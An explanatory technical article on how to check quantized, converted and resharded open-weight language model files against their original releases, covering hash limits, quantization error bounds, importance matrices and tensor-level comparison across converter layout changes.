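# Verifying quantized, converted and resharded open models against their original releases

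## What a repackaged model file is and why its hash no longer matches

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. People who do this usually run a copy that someone has converted to another format, split into files differently, or quantized, which means rounding the numbers to a small set of values so they take fewer bits to store. Anyone other than the developer who makes and republishes such a copy is a repackager. Users normally confirm a download by checking its hash, a fingerprint of the file, but the copy's hash differs from every hash the developer published, even when the repackager made no mistakes. Comparing the copy with the original therefore requires other methods.

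### From the checkpoint to the file a user runs

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in named arrays called tensors. One tensor might hold the matrix that a single layer uses to compute attention. A checkpoint is a saved set of all the tensors.

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, for example, is a programming model with about three billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen publishes the checkpoint on Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models, in a format called safetensors. A safetensors file starts with a short header that lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. Large checkpoints are split into several such files, called shards. Splitting the same tensors into more or fewer shards (resharding) changes the files but not the weights. Developers also sometimes replace files after publication, and Hugging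 Face keeps each state of a repository as a revision. Identifying the original release therefore requires both the repository and the revision.

Many local users run models with llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine, or with Ollama, a program built on it. Both read GGUF, a format that stores the weights, tokenizer, chat template and metadata in one file. The tokenizer splits text into the units the model processes, and the chat template formats conversations for the model. To make a GGUF file, a repackager downloads the original checkpoint and runs a conversion script, which writes a 16-bit version. A second program, the quantizer, then produces smaller versions with labels such as Q8_0 or Q4_K_M, where the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight. Some repackagers first run the model over a sample text to collect an importance matrix, a set of statistics the quantizer uses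 to determine which rounding errors matter most. Repackagers then upload the results, often at many quantization levels. The well-known repackager bartowski offers 23 quantized versions of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B.

Several publishers distribute repackaged files of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B under the same model name. Ollama's official library, a registry separate from Hugging Face, has its own quantized files. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) found that the ones she rebuilt were made without an importance matrix. On Hugging Face, bartowski publishes files made with one. Qwen also publishes GGUF files.

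### Number formats

Developers mostly release weights in 16-bit formats. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its magnitude, and a fraction that sets its precision. The common formats divide their bits differently between the exponent and the fraction. The table shows how each format stores a weight of 0.02.

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Nearest value to 0.02 |
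|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0199999996 |
| fp16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 0.0200042725 |
| bf16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0200195313 |

bf16 covers the same range as fp32 with far fewer digits. fp16 is finer but narrower: it has no finite value above 65,504, and anything smaller than about 0.00000003 becomes zero. Going from bf16 to fp32 loses nothing. Going from bf16 to fp16 loses nothing for weights of ordinary size, but very small weights lose digits or vanish.

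Low-bit formats work differently, because four bits allow only sixteen values. A GGUF quantizer groups weights into blocks and stores a short code for each weight plus a scale for the block. The program that runs the model multiplies each code by its block's scale to get an approximate weight back.

The saving in memory is the point of the exercise. A model with 27 billion weights takes about 54 GB at 16 bits each. Unsloth, a company that publishes many quantized models, offers Qwen3.8-27B at 29.0 GB in Q8_0 and at 17.6 GB in a 4-bit version, according to the file sizes in *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026). Only the last would fit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. (It works out at about 5.2 bits per weight rather than 4, since the scales take up room and quantizers usually keep some tensors at higher precision.)

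### What a matching hash proves

SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function that turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Even a small change to the input produces a very different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so when two hashes match, a user can treat the files as identical.

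A hash mismatch shows only that at least one bit differs, not where, how much, or whether it matters. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) compared 42 pairs of GGUF files, each pair containing the same model at the same quantization level from two different publishers. When they split the files into one-mebibyte pieces, at least 90% of the pieces were identical in 19 of the pairs, yet the whole-file hashes in those pairs were no more alike than those of two unrelated models. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) point out that llama.cpp's quantizer writes the local path of the importance matrix into the output file, so two people can compute exactly the same weights and still get different hashes because a folder name differs.

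Quantization changes far more of the file than a stray path does, because it rewrites the weights and makes the file smaller. The hashes that the developer published for the original therefore can't be used to check the quantized file. Neither can the developer's digital signature, which covers only the files whose hashes the developer listed and signed. A repackager can sign the quantized file, but as Liu and Tsai note, that only establishes who published it. Someone who had tampered with the weights could also produce a valid signature.

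### How common repackaged copies are

Hugging Face hosted 156,838 GGUF models in January 2026, with about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts, according to *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's survey for the software company Splunk. Delangue (2026), the chief executive of Hugging Face, reported 176,000 models by May. He estimated that the total grew by about 9,200 models a month in March and April, up from about 5,100 a month over the preceding autumn and winter.

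Developers do very little of this repackaging themselves. Qwen had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models, according to an August 2026 Hugging Face report that The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarizes. The same report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth third among sources of derivative models, behind Qwen and Google.

The most popular repositories come from fewer publishers, but still from many. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found 61 publishers among the 198 that contained model weights. Wang and Buyya examined the top 1,000 in the same month. Of the 100 most-downloaded language models there, 61 models were available from at least two independent publishers, with a median of three. They also found 738 groups in which different publishers offered the same model at the same quantization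 level. In 724 of these groups (98.1%), no two publishers had a byte-identical file. A user who checks one repackager's file by comparing its hash with another's will therefore almost always find a mismatch, and will learn nothing about the file from it.

The share of users who run repackaged files is harder to estimate. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) counted downloads from Hugging Face's own logs, including each user at most once a day per model. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the most-downloaded account was lmstudio-community, which publishes conversions for the desktop program LM Studio. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most-downloaded original developer. Together with two other repackaging accounts, comfy and mlx-community, it had over 22%. However, these shares cover every kind of model,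 and comfy publishes mostly image generators. Without comfy, the other two accounts had 19.0%.

For a single family of language models, the proportion can be much higher. *Darwin Family* (2026), a paper about a group of models made by merging existing ones, reports about 33,000 downloads of the official checkpoints up to April 2026, 45,700 of bartowski's GGUF files, and 17,900 of those from mradermacher (another high-volume repackager) and others. About two thirds of the downloads were therefore of repackaged copies.

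Download counts are an uncertain measure of use. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face counts requests for model files, so automated tests and bots inflate the totals, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of people adds only one. The counts also exclude Ollama's registry, and Patodiya cites an internet-wide scan that found 155,423 publicly reachable Ollama installations. The evidence supports the claim that repackagers supply a large part of what people run locally, but not a precise percentage.

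### When nobody can say where a copy came from

Researchers use these files too. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on measuring how far altered models drift from their originals, lists seven GGUF models for its tests, six of which came from repackagers.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations to detect harmful requests. One part of the study compared Qwen 2.5 32B in bf16 with a 4-bit version, using a separate probe for each. The probability that a harmful request scored above a harmless one was 0.824 in bf16 and 0.828 in 4-bit. When Schwarz inserted spaces between the letters of the requests, these figures fell to 0.732 and 0.751.

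Schwarz pins the exact revision of the bf16 checkpoint and records the hashes of the 4-bit file, but could not confirm that the 4-bit file was made from that checkpoint. Schwarz therefore could not attribute differences between the two to quantization alone, and does not conclude that 4-bit rounding hardly affects such a probe. The recorded hashes let another researcher find the identical 4-bit file, but they don't show which checkpoint it was made from. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the parent checkpoint and its revision among the things an exact rerun with a quantized model would need, along with the quantizer version, the source of the calibration text and the layers left unquantized.

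### Faithful, working and harmless

A copy is faithful if an honest conversion of the original release would produce it. In a lossless conversion, every tensor must keep its original values. In a quantized file, the stored weights must match those that the stated quantizer and settings produce from the original weights. Faithfulness does not establish that the copy works well or that the original was harmless.

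Patodiya's study shows the difference between the first two. She tested 305 builds from Ollama's official library on programming tasks and found seven that solved at most six of the 164 problems in a standard benchmark. She rebuilt five of the seven from the developers' original weights, using the recipe indicated by the files' metadata, and every tensor matched, so file corruption did not cause those five builds' low scores. Four of the five were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Adding an importance matrix, with the weights and software unchanged, raised three of those four from zero to between 76 and 113 problems solved.

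Two of the models in Schwarz's main experiment were "abliterated" versions of Llama and Qwen, in which someone had modified the model's tendency to refuse requests after its developer finished training it. Their publishers label them as abliterated. If a repackager uploaded the same weights under the plain model name, the copy would be unfaithful even though it might do well on a programming benchmark.

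Liu and Tsai say that their method of rebuilding files cannot detect malicious original weights. An honest quantization of such weights matches its rebuild perfectly. The match shows only that the copy is faithful to the original, so any assurance that the original is harmless has to come from somewhere else.

### Where differences come from

A hash mismatch looks the same whatever caused it, and most causes are innocent.

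Rounding alone produces large differences between two legitimate copies of a model. In 23 of Wang and Buyya's 42 pairs, the publishers had used different calibration settings, for instance because only one of them used an importance matrix. In those pairs, a median of 81.0% of the bytes that could be lined up between the two files were equal. Roughly one byte in five therefore differed without any tampering, and a malicious edit might change far fewer.

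Honest mistakes include converting the wrong revision or using an outdated converter. Patodiya found that 26 of the 305 Ollama builds lacked a metadata field that controls how the program splits text before tokenizing it, two years after llama.cpp's maintainers had fixed the converter. More than half of the 26 worked anyway. Checkers also make mistakes. In the first version of her study, Patodiya chose reference copies by distributor, without matching the quantization recipe, and reported Ollama's failing files as defective conversions. The matched rebuilds showed that the conversions were not defective.

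The remaining cause of a mismatch is deliberate change, in which a dishonest repackager starts from a clean original and ships something other than a faithful conversion. The change may be outside the weights, where comparing tensors would not reveal it. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes an impostor copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that reached Hugging Face's trending list, with over 200,000 recorded downloads, before the site removed it in May 2026. The uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines.

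## How quantization changes the weights, and by how much

Rounding changes almost every weight in a quantized file, but only by a limited amount. Anyone with the file can calculate this limit from the numbers stored in it. A checker needs the limit to judge whether a copy differs from its original release by more than rounding alone would explain.

### Rounding to a grid

The simplest 4-bit formats replace each weight in a block with the nearest of sixteen evenly spaced values. The quantizer places one grid value on the block's smallest weight, one on its largest, and spreads the other fourteen evenly between them. It then stores a code from 0 to 15 for each weight:

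scale = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 15

code = (weight − minimum) / scale, rounded to a whole number

recovered weight = scale × code + minimum

The minimum here is the smallest weight, and the scale is the step between neighboring grid values. ggml, the library that does the numerical work in llama.cpp, uses this method in its Q4_1 format, with blocks of 32 weights. In a shorter example block of eight, the weights run from −0.062 to 0.058, so the scale is 0.120 / 15 = 0.008.

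| Weight | (Weight − minimum) / scale | Code | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.062 | 0 | 0 | −0.062 | 0 |
| −0.035 | 3.375 | 3 | −0.038 | −0.003 |
| −0.021 | 5.125 | 5 | −0.022 | −0.001 |
| −0.009 | 6.625 | 7 | −0.006 | +0.003 |
| 0.004 | 8.25 | 8 | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| 0.017 | 9.875 | 10 | 0.018 | +0.001 |
| 0.031 | 11.625 | 12 | 0.034 | +0.003 |
| 0.058 | 15 | 15 | 0.058 | 0 |

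(ggml also rounds the scale and the minimum to 16 bits, which in this example moves the recovered weights by less than a hundredth of a step.)

Rounding to a whole number changes a value by at most one half. After multiplying by the scale, the error in the weight is therefore at most half a step, or 0.004 here.

The typical error is smaller. If the density of the weights changes little within one step, an error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −step/2 and +step/2. The average squared error is then step²/12, so the root-mean-square error is step/√12, or about 0.29 of a step. For the example, this predicts 0.0023. The eight errors in the table have a lower root mean square, 0.0020, because the two end weights sit exactly on the grid and have no error. The root mean square of the other six errors is 0.0023.

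In some simple formats, the error can exceed the half-step limit. Q4_0, for example, stores no minimum. It uses codes from −8 to 7 and sets the scale so that the weight with the largest magnitude gets code −8. If that weight is −0.080, the step is 0.010 and the highest value on the grid is 0.070. A weight of 0.079 in the same block is then reconstructed as 0.070, an error of 0.9 steps.

### How the k-quants choose a grid

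When the grid runs between the two most extreme weights in a block, those two weights determine the precision for the whole block. The k-quants instead search for a scale and minimum that give a smaller total error. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) wrote this procedure out as an algorithm, which to their knowledge nobody had done outside the source code. For Q4_K without an importance matrix, it works as follows.

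1. The quantizer takes 256 consecutive weights, called a superblock, and divides them into eight sub-blocks of 32.
2. It gives each weight an importance, equal to the root mean square of its sub-block plus the weight's own magnitude. Errors in large weights therefore count for more.
3. It rounds each sub-block as in the example above and adds up the squared errors, multiplied by the importances.
4. It tries 21 candidate steps, from 1/14 to 1/16 of the sub-block's range. For each one it rounds the weights to codes, then keeps the codes fixed and calculates the scale and minimum that fit them best. It adopts the result if the total error is lower than the best so far.
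5. It rounds the scales and minimums themselves. The largest of the eight scales, divided by 63, becomes a 16-bit number for the superblock, and each sub-block's scale becomes a 6-bit multiple of it. The minimums get the same treatment.
6. It rounds the original weights again, using the scales and minimums as stored. Any code that would fall outside 0 to 15 becomes 0 or 15.

The fit in step 4 is weighted least squares. For weights x, codes q and importances w, the quantizer looks for the scale s and minimum m that minimize Σw(x − (sq + m))². Setting the derivatives with respect to s and m to zero gives

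s = (Σw · Σwxq − Σwx · Σwq) / D

m = (Σwq² · Σwx − Σwq · Σwxq) / D

where D = Σw · Σwq² − (Σwq)². With the eight weights in the table, their existing codes and equal importances, the formulas give a scale of 0.00782 and a minimum of −0.0608. The smallest and largest weights no longer come back exactly, but the total squared error falls by 16%.

Step 5 keeps the format small. According to the page for Modular's *block_Q4_K*, a data structure in the company's Mojo programming language, a superblock contains 128 bytes of 4-bit codes, 12 bytes of 6-bit scales and minimums, and two 16-bit numbers. That is 144 bytes for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_1 needs 5 bits per weight because it stores two 16-bit numbers for every 32 weights.

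The other k-quants have the same structure with different dimensions. The layouts below come from Egashira and colleagues, and the same count gives the bits per weight.

| Format | Sub-blocks per superblock | Bits per stored scale | Stores minimums | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 16 of 16 weights | 4 | yes | 2.625 |
| Q3_K | 16 of 16 weights | 6 | no | 3.4375 |
| Q4_K | 8 of 32 weights | 6 | yes | 4.5 |
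| Q5_K | 8 of 32 weights | 6 | yes | 5.5 |
| Q6_K | 16 of 16 weights | 8 | no | 6.5625 |

The search itself also varies. Q2_K minimizes absolute errors instead of squared ones, for example, and Q3_K improves its codes one at a time.

In a k-quant, a weight within the stored grid is off by at most half a step, but a weight beyond the grid's ends can be off by more. A candidate step of 1/16 of the range produces a grid one step too short to cover every weight, and the search will accept it if it reduces the error on the other weights enough. Rounding the scales can shorten a grid further. If a sub-block's scale comes out at 10.5 units and the quantizer stores it as 10, the grid loses about 5% of its length, or about three quarters of a step out of fifteen. A checker who treats half a step as a strict maximum will therefore find violations at the ends of the grids in legitimate files.

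Because the search fits one scale to each sub-block, changing a single original weight can change the recovered values of all 32 weights in that sub-block. If the sub-block has the largest scale or minimum, the change can affect all 256 weights in the superblock. It cannot affect other superblocks as long as the importance matrix stays the same.

### What an importance matrix changes

A layer multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results, so an error in a weight changes the output more if that weight's input is usually large. If the error is e and the input is a, the layer's output changes by e × a, and the squared change is e² × a². An importance matrix contains the average of a² for each input, measured while the model processes a calibration text. An input typically ten times larger than another gets a hundred times its importance.

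When a repackager supplies this matrix, ggml multiplies each recorded value by a term that grows with the size of the weight and uses the product as the importance in the least-squares fit. It also tries 37 candidate steps instead of 21, and weights the errors when it rounds the scales. The format stays the same, and the program that runs the model recovers the weights in the same way. Patodiya's working and failing builds of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B used the same mix of formats and differed only in the scales, minimums and codes the quantizer chose.

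A checker does not have to undo anything here before comparing the file with the original, because each weight is still rounded to a grid value near its original value. The errors may be slightly larger on an unweighted measure, since the quantizer accepted larger errors on unimportant weights to get smaller errors on important ones.

Anyone trying to reproduce the file needs the matrix itself. Liu and Tsai recomputed bartowski's published matrix for Qwen3.5-0.8B from the same calibration text. Their values differed from the published ones by a median of 0.0055%, but quantizing with them changed 141 of the file's 335 tensors.

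### Why Q4_K_M names a mix of formats

Q4_K is a format for a tensor, while Q4_K_M is a recipe for a whole file. The recipe assigns most tensors to Q4_K and gives more bits to those where errors tend to reduce the model's quality most. The file's type map is the resulting list of tensors and their formats.

The default rules appear in *llama-quant.cpp*, a copy of llama.cpp's quantizer code in the related speech-recognition project whisper.cpp. Under Q4_K_M, the output tensor, which turns the model's final state into a score for each possible next token, gets Q6_K. In about half the layers, attn_v (part of the attention mechanism) and ffn_down (the last matrix of the feed-forward part) also get Q6_K. These are the first eighth of the layers, the last eighth and every third one in between, or 16 layers in a 32-layer model. The rules have exceptions for particular architectures and sizes. Some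 rules also depend on whether the repackager supplied an importance matrix, so adding one can change the type map as well as the rounding.

In Llama-3.1-8B, these rules put about 1.53 billion of the 8.03 billion weights in Q6_K and the rest in Q4_K. The average is therefore 4.89 bits per weight, which matches the figure in the manual for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool. Q4_K_S promotes fewer tensors to higher precision and averages 4.67 bits per weight.

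Repackagers can override the rules for any tensor without changing the label. Liu and Tsai found that bartowski's Q4_K_M files for three Qwen3.5 models differ from the default map in 75 to 100 tensors each. Some of those tensors stay at 32 bits and others use Q5_K, Q6_K or Q8_0. Relying on the label alone would give the wrong limit for many of them, so a checker should read each tensor's format from the file's header, which lists them all, and calculate the step for each tensor separately.

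### Methods that move weights before rounding them

The formats described so far round each original weight to a nearby value. GPTQ, AWQ and rotation methods change the weights before rounding them, so subtracting the original weights directly can show large differences even when the file is a genuine quantization of the original model.

**GPTQ** is designed to preserve each layer's outputs on a calibration text, even if individual weights end up further from their originals. It rounds a weight matrix one input column at a time. After rounding each column, it adjusts the weights in the remaining columns to cancel as much of the new output error as possible. Suppose two inputs nearly always have the same value, and each has a weight of 0.4 on a grid with values at 0 and 1. Ordinary rounding sets both weights to 0, so their sum falls from 0.8 to 0. GPTQ rounds the first to 0, raises the second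 to 0.8 to compensate, and rounds that to 1. The sum is off by only 0.2, but the second weight has moved 0.6 of a step from its original value. Over many columns, these adjustments can add up to a larger change.

A checker can't reverse these shifts from the data stored in the file. The recovered weights still correspond one to one with the originals, so they can be compared directly, but the differences may exceed half a quantization step. A checker can rerun GPTQ with the same calibration text and settings, or settle for comparing the layers' outputs. Some GPTQ files also assign columns to scales out of order, and for these the checker needs to apply the stored index to recover the weights correctly.

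**AWQ** (activation-aware weight quantization) multiplies the weight columns that receive large inputs by a factor greater than one before rounding. It divides the corresponding inputs by the same factor, usually by changing the tensor just before the matrix, so that the model's output is unchanged before rounding. If the rounding step stays about the same, a factor of 2 halves the effective rounding error in that column. A direct comparison with the original would also show every weight in the column at about twice its original value.

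The checker must remove the scaling factors before comparing the weights. If AWQ put the division into a normalization tensor, the checker can recover the factors by dividing the original tensor by the copy's version, which quantized files usually keep at high precision. If the division went into another quantized matrix, the checker must estimate the factors from the rounded weights or get them from the publisher. Dividing each column by its factor then restores the original scale, and the limit for that column becomes half a step divided by the factor. Weights that AWQ clipped to narrow the range will still exceed this limit.

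This can affect GGUF files too. Patodiya used GGUF files from Qwen whose metadata includes the label "Instruct-AWQ", which suggests that Qwen rescaled the weights before quantizing them. A checker who ignored such a label could mistake the developer's own file for an altered model.

**Rotation methods**, such as QuaRot and SpinQuant, multiply a weight matrix W by an orthogonal (length-preserving) matrix R and apply the inverse rotation to the inputs, so that (WR)(Rᵀx) = Wx. The rotation spreads unusually large values over many positions, which narrows the range and allows a smaller quantization step. Each stored weight is then a combination of many original weights, so the checker must multiply by Rᵀ before comparing individual positions. That requires the rotation matrix or the random seed that generated it. Many of these methods also merge the normalization tensors into neighboring matrices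 before rotating, which the checker must also account for.

Rotating back leaves the total squared error in each row unchanged, so the step/√12 estimate still holds. But individual errors can now exceed the half-step limit, because each recovered weight's error combines many rounding errors. In a row of n weights, the error in one of them could in principle reach √n/2 steps. In practice the errors roughly follow a bell curve, with no sharp cutoff.

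With any method, the verifier has to use the checkpoint that the repackager quantized as the reference. If the release was made with quantization-aware training, that checkpoint may differ from the main 16-bit one.

### Comparing with the original or with another quantized copy

Nearly every weight in a quantized file differs from the original release, because the original values almost never fall exactly on the quantization grid. The main exceptions are weights of exactly zero, in formats whose grid includes zero.

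These differences are easiest to judge relative to the spread of weights in the tensor. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Liu and Tsai found that a typical Q4_K step was 0.27 of the tensor's standard deviation. Normally distributed weights would give the same figure, because 32 values drawn from a normal distribution span about 4.1 standard deviations on average, and the step is a fifteenth of that span. Dividing the step by √12 gives a typical rounding error of about 0.08 standard deviations. Each extra bit roughly halves the step, to 0.13 in Q5_K and 0.06 in Q6_K, with errors of about 0.04 and 0.02.

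Two honest quantizations of the same original can be far closer to each other than either is to the original. Liu and Tsai quantized the 1.5B model twice with the same inputs, changing only a compiler setting that affects the arithmetic of the scale search. In the Q4_K_M files, 0.22% of the weights differed, which is still more than three million. Half of these differed by less than 0.014 standard deviations, about a twentieth of a step, because a sub-block's scale had changed slightly. A few landed on the other side of a rounding boundary and moved by a whole step, so the 99th percentile of the differences was 0.26 standard deviations. In the Q5_K_M files, only 0.056% of the weights differed.

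Copies from different publishers fall between these cases, because the publishers may have used different importance matrices. If both copies store a tensor in the same format, each recovered weight is within about half a step of the original weight, so the two recovered weights differ by at most about one step, except at the ends of the grid. Many of the stored codes will still match, as they did in Wang and Buyya's pairs.

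Counting changed weights is therefore informative only when the checker can compare the file with an honest quantization made from the same inputs. Close to 100% of the weights differ from the original release whether or not anyone has tampered with the file, so a checker who has only the original must look at the size and pattern of the differences instead.

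## Comparing tensors when the conversion should lose nothing

Many repackaged copies involve no low-bit rounding. A repackager may split a checkpoint into different shards, or convert it from bf16 to fp32 or from safetensors to a 16-bit GGUF file. In these cases, a checker can require every weight to match exactly and investigate any mismatch. The 16-bit GGUF file matters even to people who never run it, because the quantizer makes the smaller versions from it.

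### The procedure

The checker needs the original release at a known revision, the copy, and the source code of the converter that made the copy. The comparison has five steps.

1. List the name, number format and shape of every tensor on both sides. Both containers keep this information in a header, so the list doesn't require a full download. Liu and Tsai read the headers of 198 GGUF repositories by fetching 8 to 16 MB from each.
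2. Match the names. The tensor that a safetensors file calls `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` is `blk.0.attn_q.weight` in GGUF. GGUF also lists dimensions in reverse, so a 1024 × 4096 matrix appears as 4096 × 1024 although its bytes are in the same order.
3. Apply the converter's known layout changes to the original tensors, or undo them in the copy.
4. Compare the format, shape and bytes of each pair.
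5. Account for every tensor left over on either side.

The converter's log helps match tensors. A log that a user posted in the Hugging Face discussion *Thanks, How ?* lists each tensor's GGUF name, source format, stored format and shape.

A comparison that only goes through the original's tensor names will miss any extra tensors in the copy, so these need attention. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B has 12 tensors in each of its 36 layers, plus an embedding matrix and a final normalization tensor, for a total of 434. Patodiya counted 434 in her GGUF rebuilds but 435 in Qwen's files labeled "Instruct-AWQ", which have a separate output matrix.

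Some extra tensors are routine. Phi-3.5-mini has 195 tensors in safetensors and 197 in GGUF, because the converter writes two lists of position-scaling factors as tensors. The checker can find those lists in the original's configuration file. Tensors can also be missing for legitimate reasons. For a model that accepts images, the converter puts the vision part in a separate file. It also drops some stored constants that llama.cpp recalculates.

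### Why sorted tensor hashes survive resharding

The hash of a safetensors shard covers the header, which gives each tensor's position in the file, and the tensors that follow it. Moving a tensor to another shard therefore changes the hashes of both files, but it doesn't change the tensor's bytes or a hash of those bytes alone.

To compare two checkpoints regardless of how their publishers split them into files, the checker hashes each tensor separately. The checker writes each hash on a line with the tensor's name, format and shape, then sorts the lines by name. Identical sets of tensors produce identical lists, so a single hash of the sorted list can identify the whole set of weights.

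Each hash must stay with its tensor's name, because a layer's key and value matrices often have the same shape, and swapping them would break the model without changing the set of hashes. Each line should also include the tensor's format and shape, because the same bytes represent different weights when read as fp16 instead of bf16, or with a different row length.

In Patodiya's study, the planned check hashed tensors in the order they appeared in each file, without sorting them, and reported every uncalibrated rebuild as different from the Ollama file. She found the matches only when she compared type, shape and bytes while ignoring order and metadata. Her Qwen rebuilds still differed from Ollama's files in metadata such as names, license, default sampling settings and two tokenizer flags.

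Tensor hashes can also reveal that two apparently independent copies are the same quantization. Patodiya found that Ollama's 2-bit build of phi3.5 circulates on Hugging Face under three other names. Two of those uploads are byte-identical to Ollama's file, so ordinary file hashes show the match. The third has a different file hash but identical tensors. Its agreement with Ollama's build is therefore not independent confirmation of that build, because both contain the same quantization.

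### When changing the number format is exact

Converting a bf16 weight to fp32 only appends 16 zero bits. A checker can verify an fp32 copy of a bf16 release by confirming that the first 16 bits of every weight equal the original and the last 16 are zero.

Converting bf16 to fp16 is guaranteed to be exact only for magnitudes from 2^−17, or about 0.0000076, to 65,280. A bf16 number has eight significant bits, so a value between 2^e and 2^(e+1) is a multiple of 2^(e−7). The smallest spacing in fp16 is 2^−24, so e must be at least −17 for every such value to fit exactly. The next bf16 number above 65,280 is 65,536, which overflows in fp16. The table shows one weight of each kind.

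| bf16 weight | Value after conversion to fp16 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0200195313 | 0.0200195313 | exact |
| 0.000000998378 | 0.00000101328 | rounded, 1.5% larger |
| 0.0000000200234 | 0 | lost |
| 70,144 | infinity | overflow |

A few weights below 2^−17 also survive, because their last fraction bits are zero. If a model's weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 0.03% of them are below that threshold, or roughly 900,000 in a model with three billion weights. Rounding moves each by at most 0.00000003, which is far too little to affect quality. But a correctly made fp16 copy of a bf16 release will still usually fail a test that requires every value to be unchanged. Qwen's conversion guide begins with a command that writes an fp16 file of Qwen3-8B, then notes that the Qwen3 models were trained in bf16. Writing a bf16 GGUF file instead avoids the problem.

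Converting the copy back to the original's format before comparing can hide changes, because that conversion rounds. In the range of ordinary weights, seven other fp16 numbers lie between each pair of neighboring bf16 numbers. Someone could change a weight in the fp16 file from 0.0200195 to 0.0200348, and converting it back to bf16 would return the original 0.0200195. Even more changes could go unnoticed in an fp32 copy, because about 65,000 fp32 values round to each bf16 number.

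Casting back proves equality only if that cast itself loses nothing. Two other comparisons are safer:

- Convert both sides to fp32, which can represent every bf16 and fp16 value exactly. If the results match, the weights are equal.
- Convert the original to the copy's format and compare the bytes. A match proves that the copy is a correct conversion, even if some small weights were rounded on the way.

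If converting the original to fp16 and back returns every value unchanged, the conversion is exact. A byte match between the fp16 version of the original and the copy then proves that the copy's weights equal the original's.

A file labeled fp16 also contains some fp32 tensors. llama.cpp's older conversion script stores all one-dimensional tensors in fp32 because most of the code that uses them accepts only fp32, and the current script also stores them that way. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 181 of the 434 tensors are stored this way. Their bytes differ from the bf16 original even though every value is the same.

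Occasionally, two copies in the same format have equal values but different bytes. For example, floating-point formats have both a positive and a negative zero. Liu and Tsai found a similar case while rebuilding 8-bit files of two Qwen3.5 models. For blocks of all zeros, the Arm and x86 versions of the quantizer wrote different codes that represent the same weights. When bytes differ, the checker should compare the decoded values before concluding that anyone changed the weights.

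### Layout changes that converters make

A converter often has to rearrange weights because llama.cpp performs the same calculation in a different order from the developer's code. The changes depend on the model's architecture. The table lists the main ones in llama.cpp's conversion code.

| Change | Original release | GGUF file | How to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split attention matrix | queries, keys and values in one matrix | sometimes three matrices | separate the original's rows into the three groups |
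| Reordered rows | halves of each attention head in sequence | halves interleaved | apply the same reordering |
| Stacked experts | one matrix per expert | one three-dimensional tensor per layer | stack the originals in numerical order |
| Tied embeddings | one matrix for input and output | sometimes a second copy | check that the second copy equals the first |
| Padded embeddings | more rows than the tokenizer has tokens | sometimes fewer rows | compare the rows that tokens use |
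| Normalization offset | w, which the model uses as 1 + w | 1 + w | add 1 to the original |
| FP8 weights | 8-bit weights and separate scales | 16-bit weights | multiply by the scales and round |

Phi-3.5-mini stores each layer's attention query, key and value weights in a single matrix of 9,216 rows, and the GGUF file keeps it whole. The converter splits InternLM2's combined matrix into three. It keeps GPT-NeoX's matrix in one piece but regroups the rows, which the original release arranges head by head.

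The row reordering comes from rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys. Hugging Face's version of Llama pairs each row in the first half of an attention head with the corresponding row in the second half, while llama.cpp pairs adjacent rows. For a head with eight rows numbered 0 to 7, the converter writes them in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7. The key matrix often has fewer heads than the query matrix, so the checker must use the right head count for each.

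Row order within a tensor matters, unlike the order of tensors within a file. In 2026, llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path* fixed converter code for Nvidia's 4-bit NVFP4 format that had failed to reorder the rows of the query and key tensors. The error made TinyLlama-1.1B produce gibberish, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 4,419. Putting the rows in the correct order reduced it to 43.9. The faulty file contained all the weights, so a check that ignored row order would have passed it.

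Not every architecture needs this step. The converter doesn't reorder the rows of Qwen2.5, for instance. The checker should follow the converter's code for the architecture in question, because the model's own code may not show whether the rows were reordered. In a GitHub discussion, FdyCN (2024) tried to find out why the converter reordered the rows of MiniCPM, but the only matching step in the model's code was switched off by default.

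A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each layer and uses only a few for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers, with three matrices per expert, so the original release has 18,432 expert matrices. The converter stacks them into 144 tensors. A checker who sorts the original names alphabetically before stacking will put expert 10 ahead of expert 2 and get a false mismatch.

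**Embeddings.** Many small models use the same matrix to read input tokens and to score output tokens, and their GGUF files usually store it once. InstructLab, an open-source project for customizing language models, told users to patch the converter to write the matrix a second time as `output.weight`. The resulting file has one extra tensor, and the checker can confirm that the two tensors are equal.

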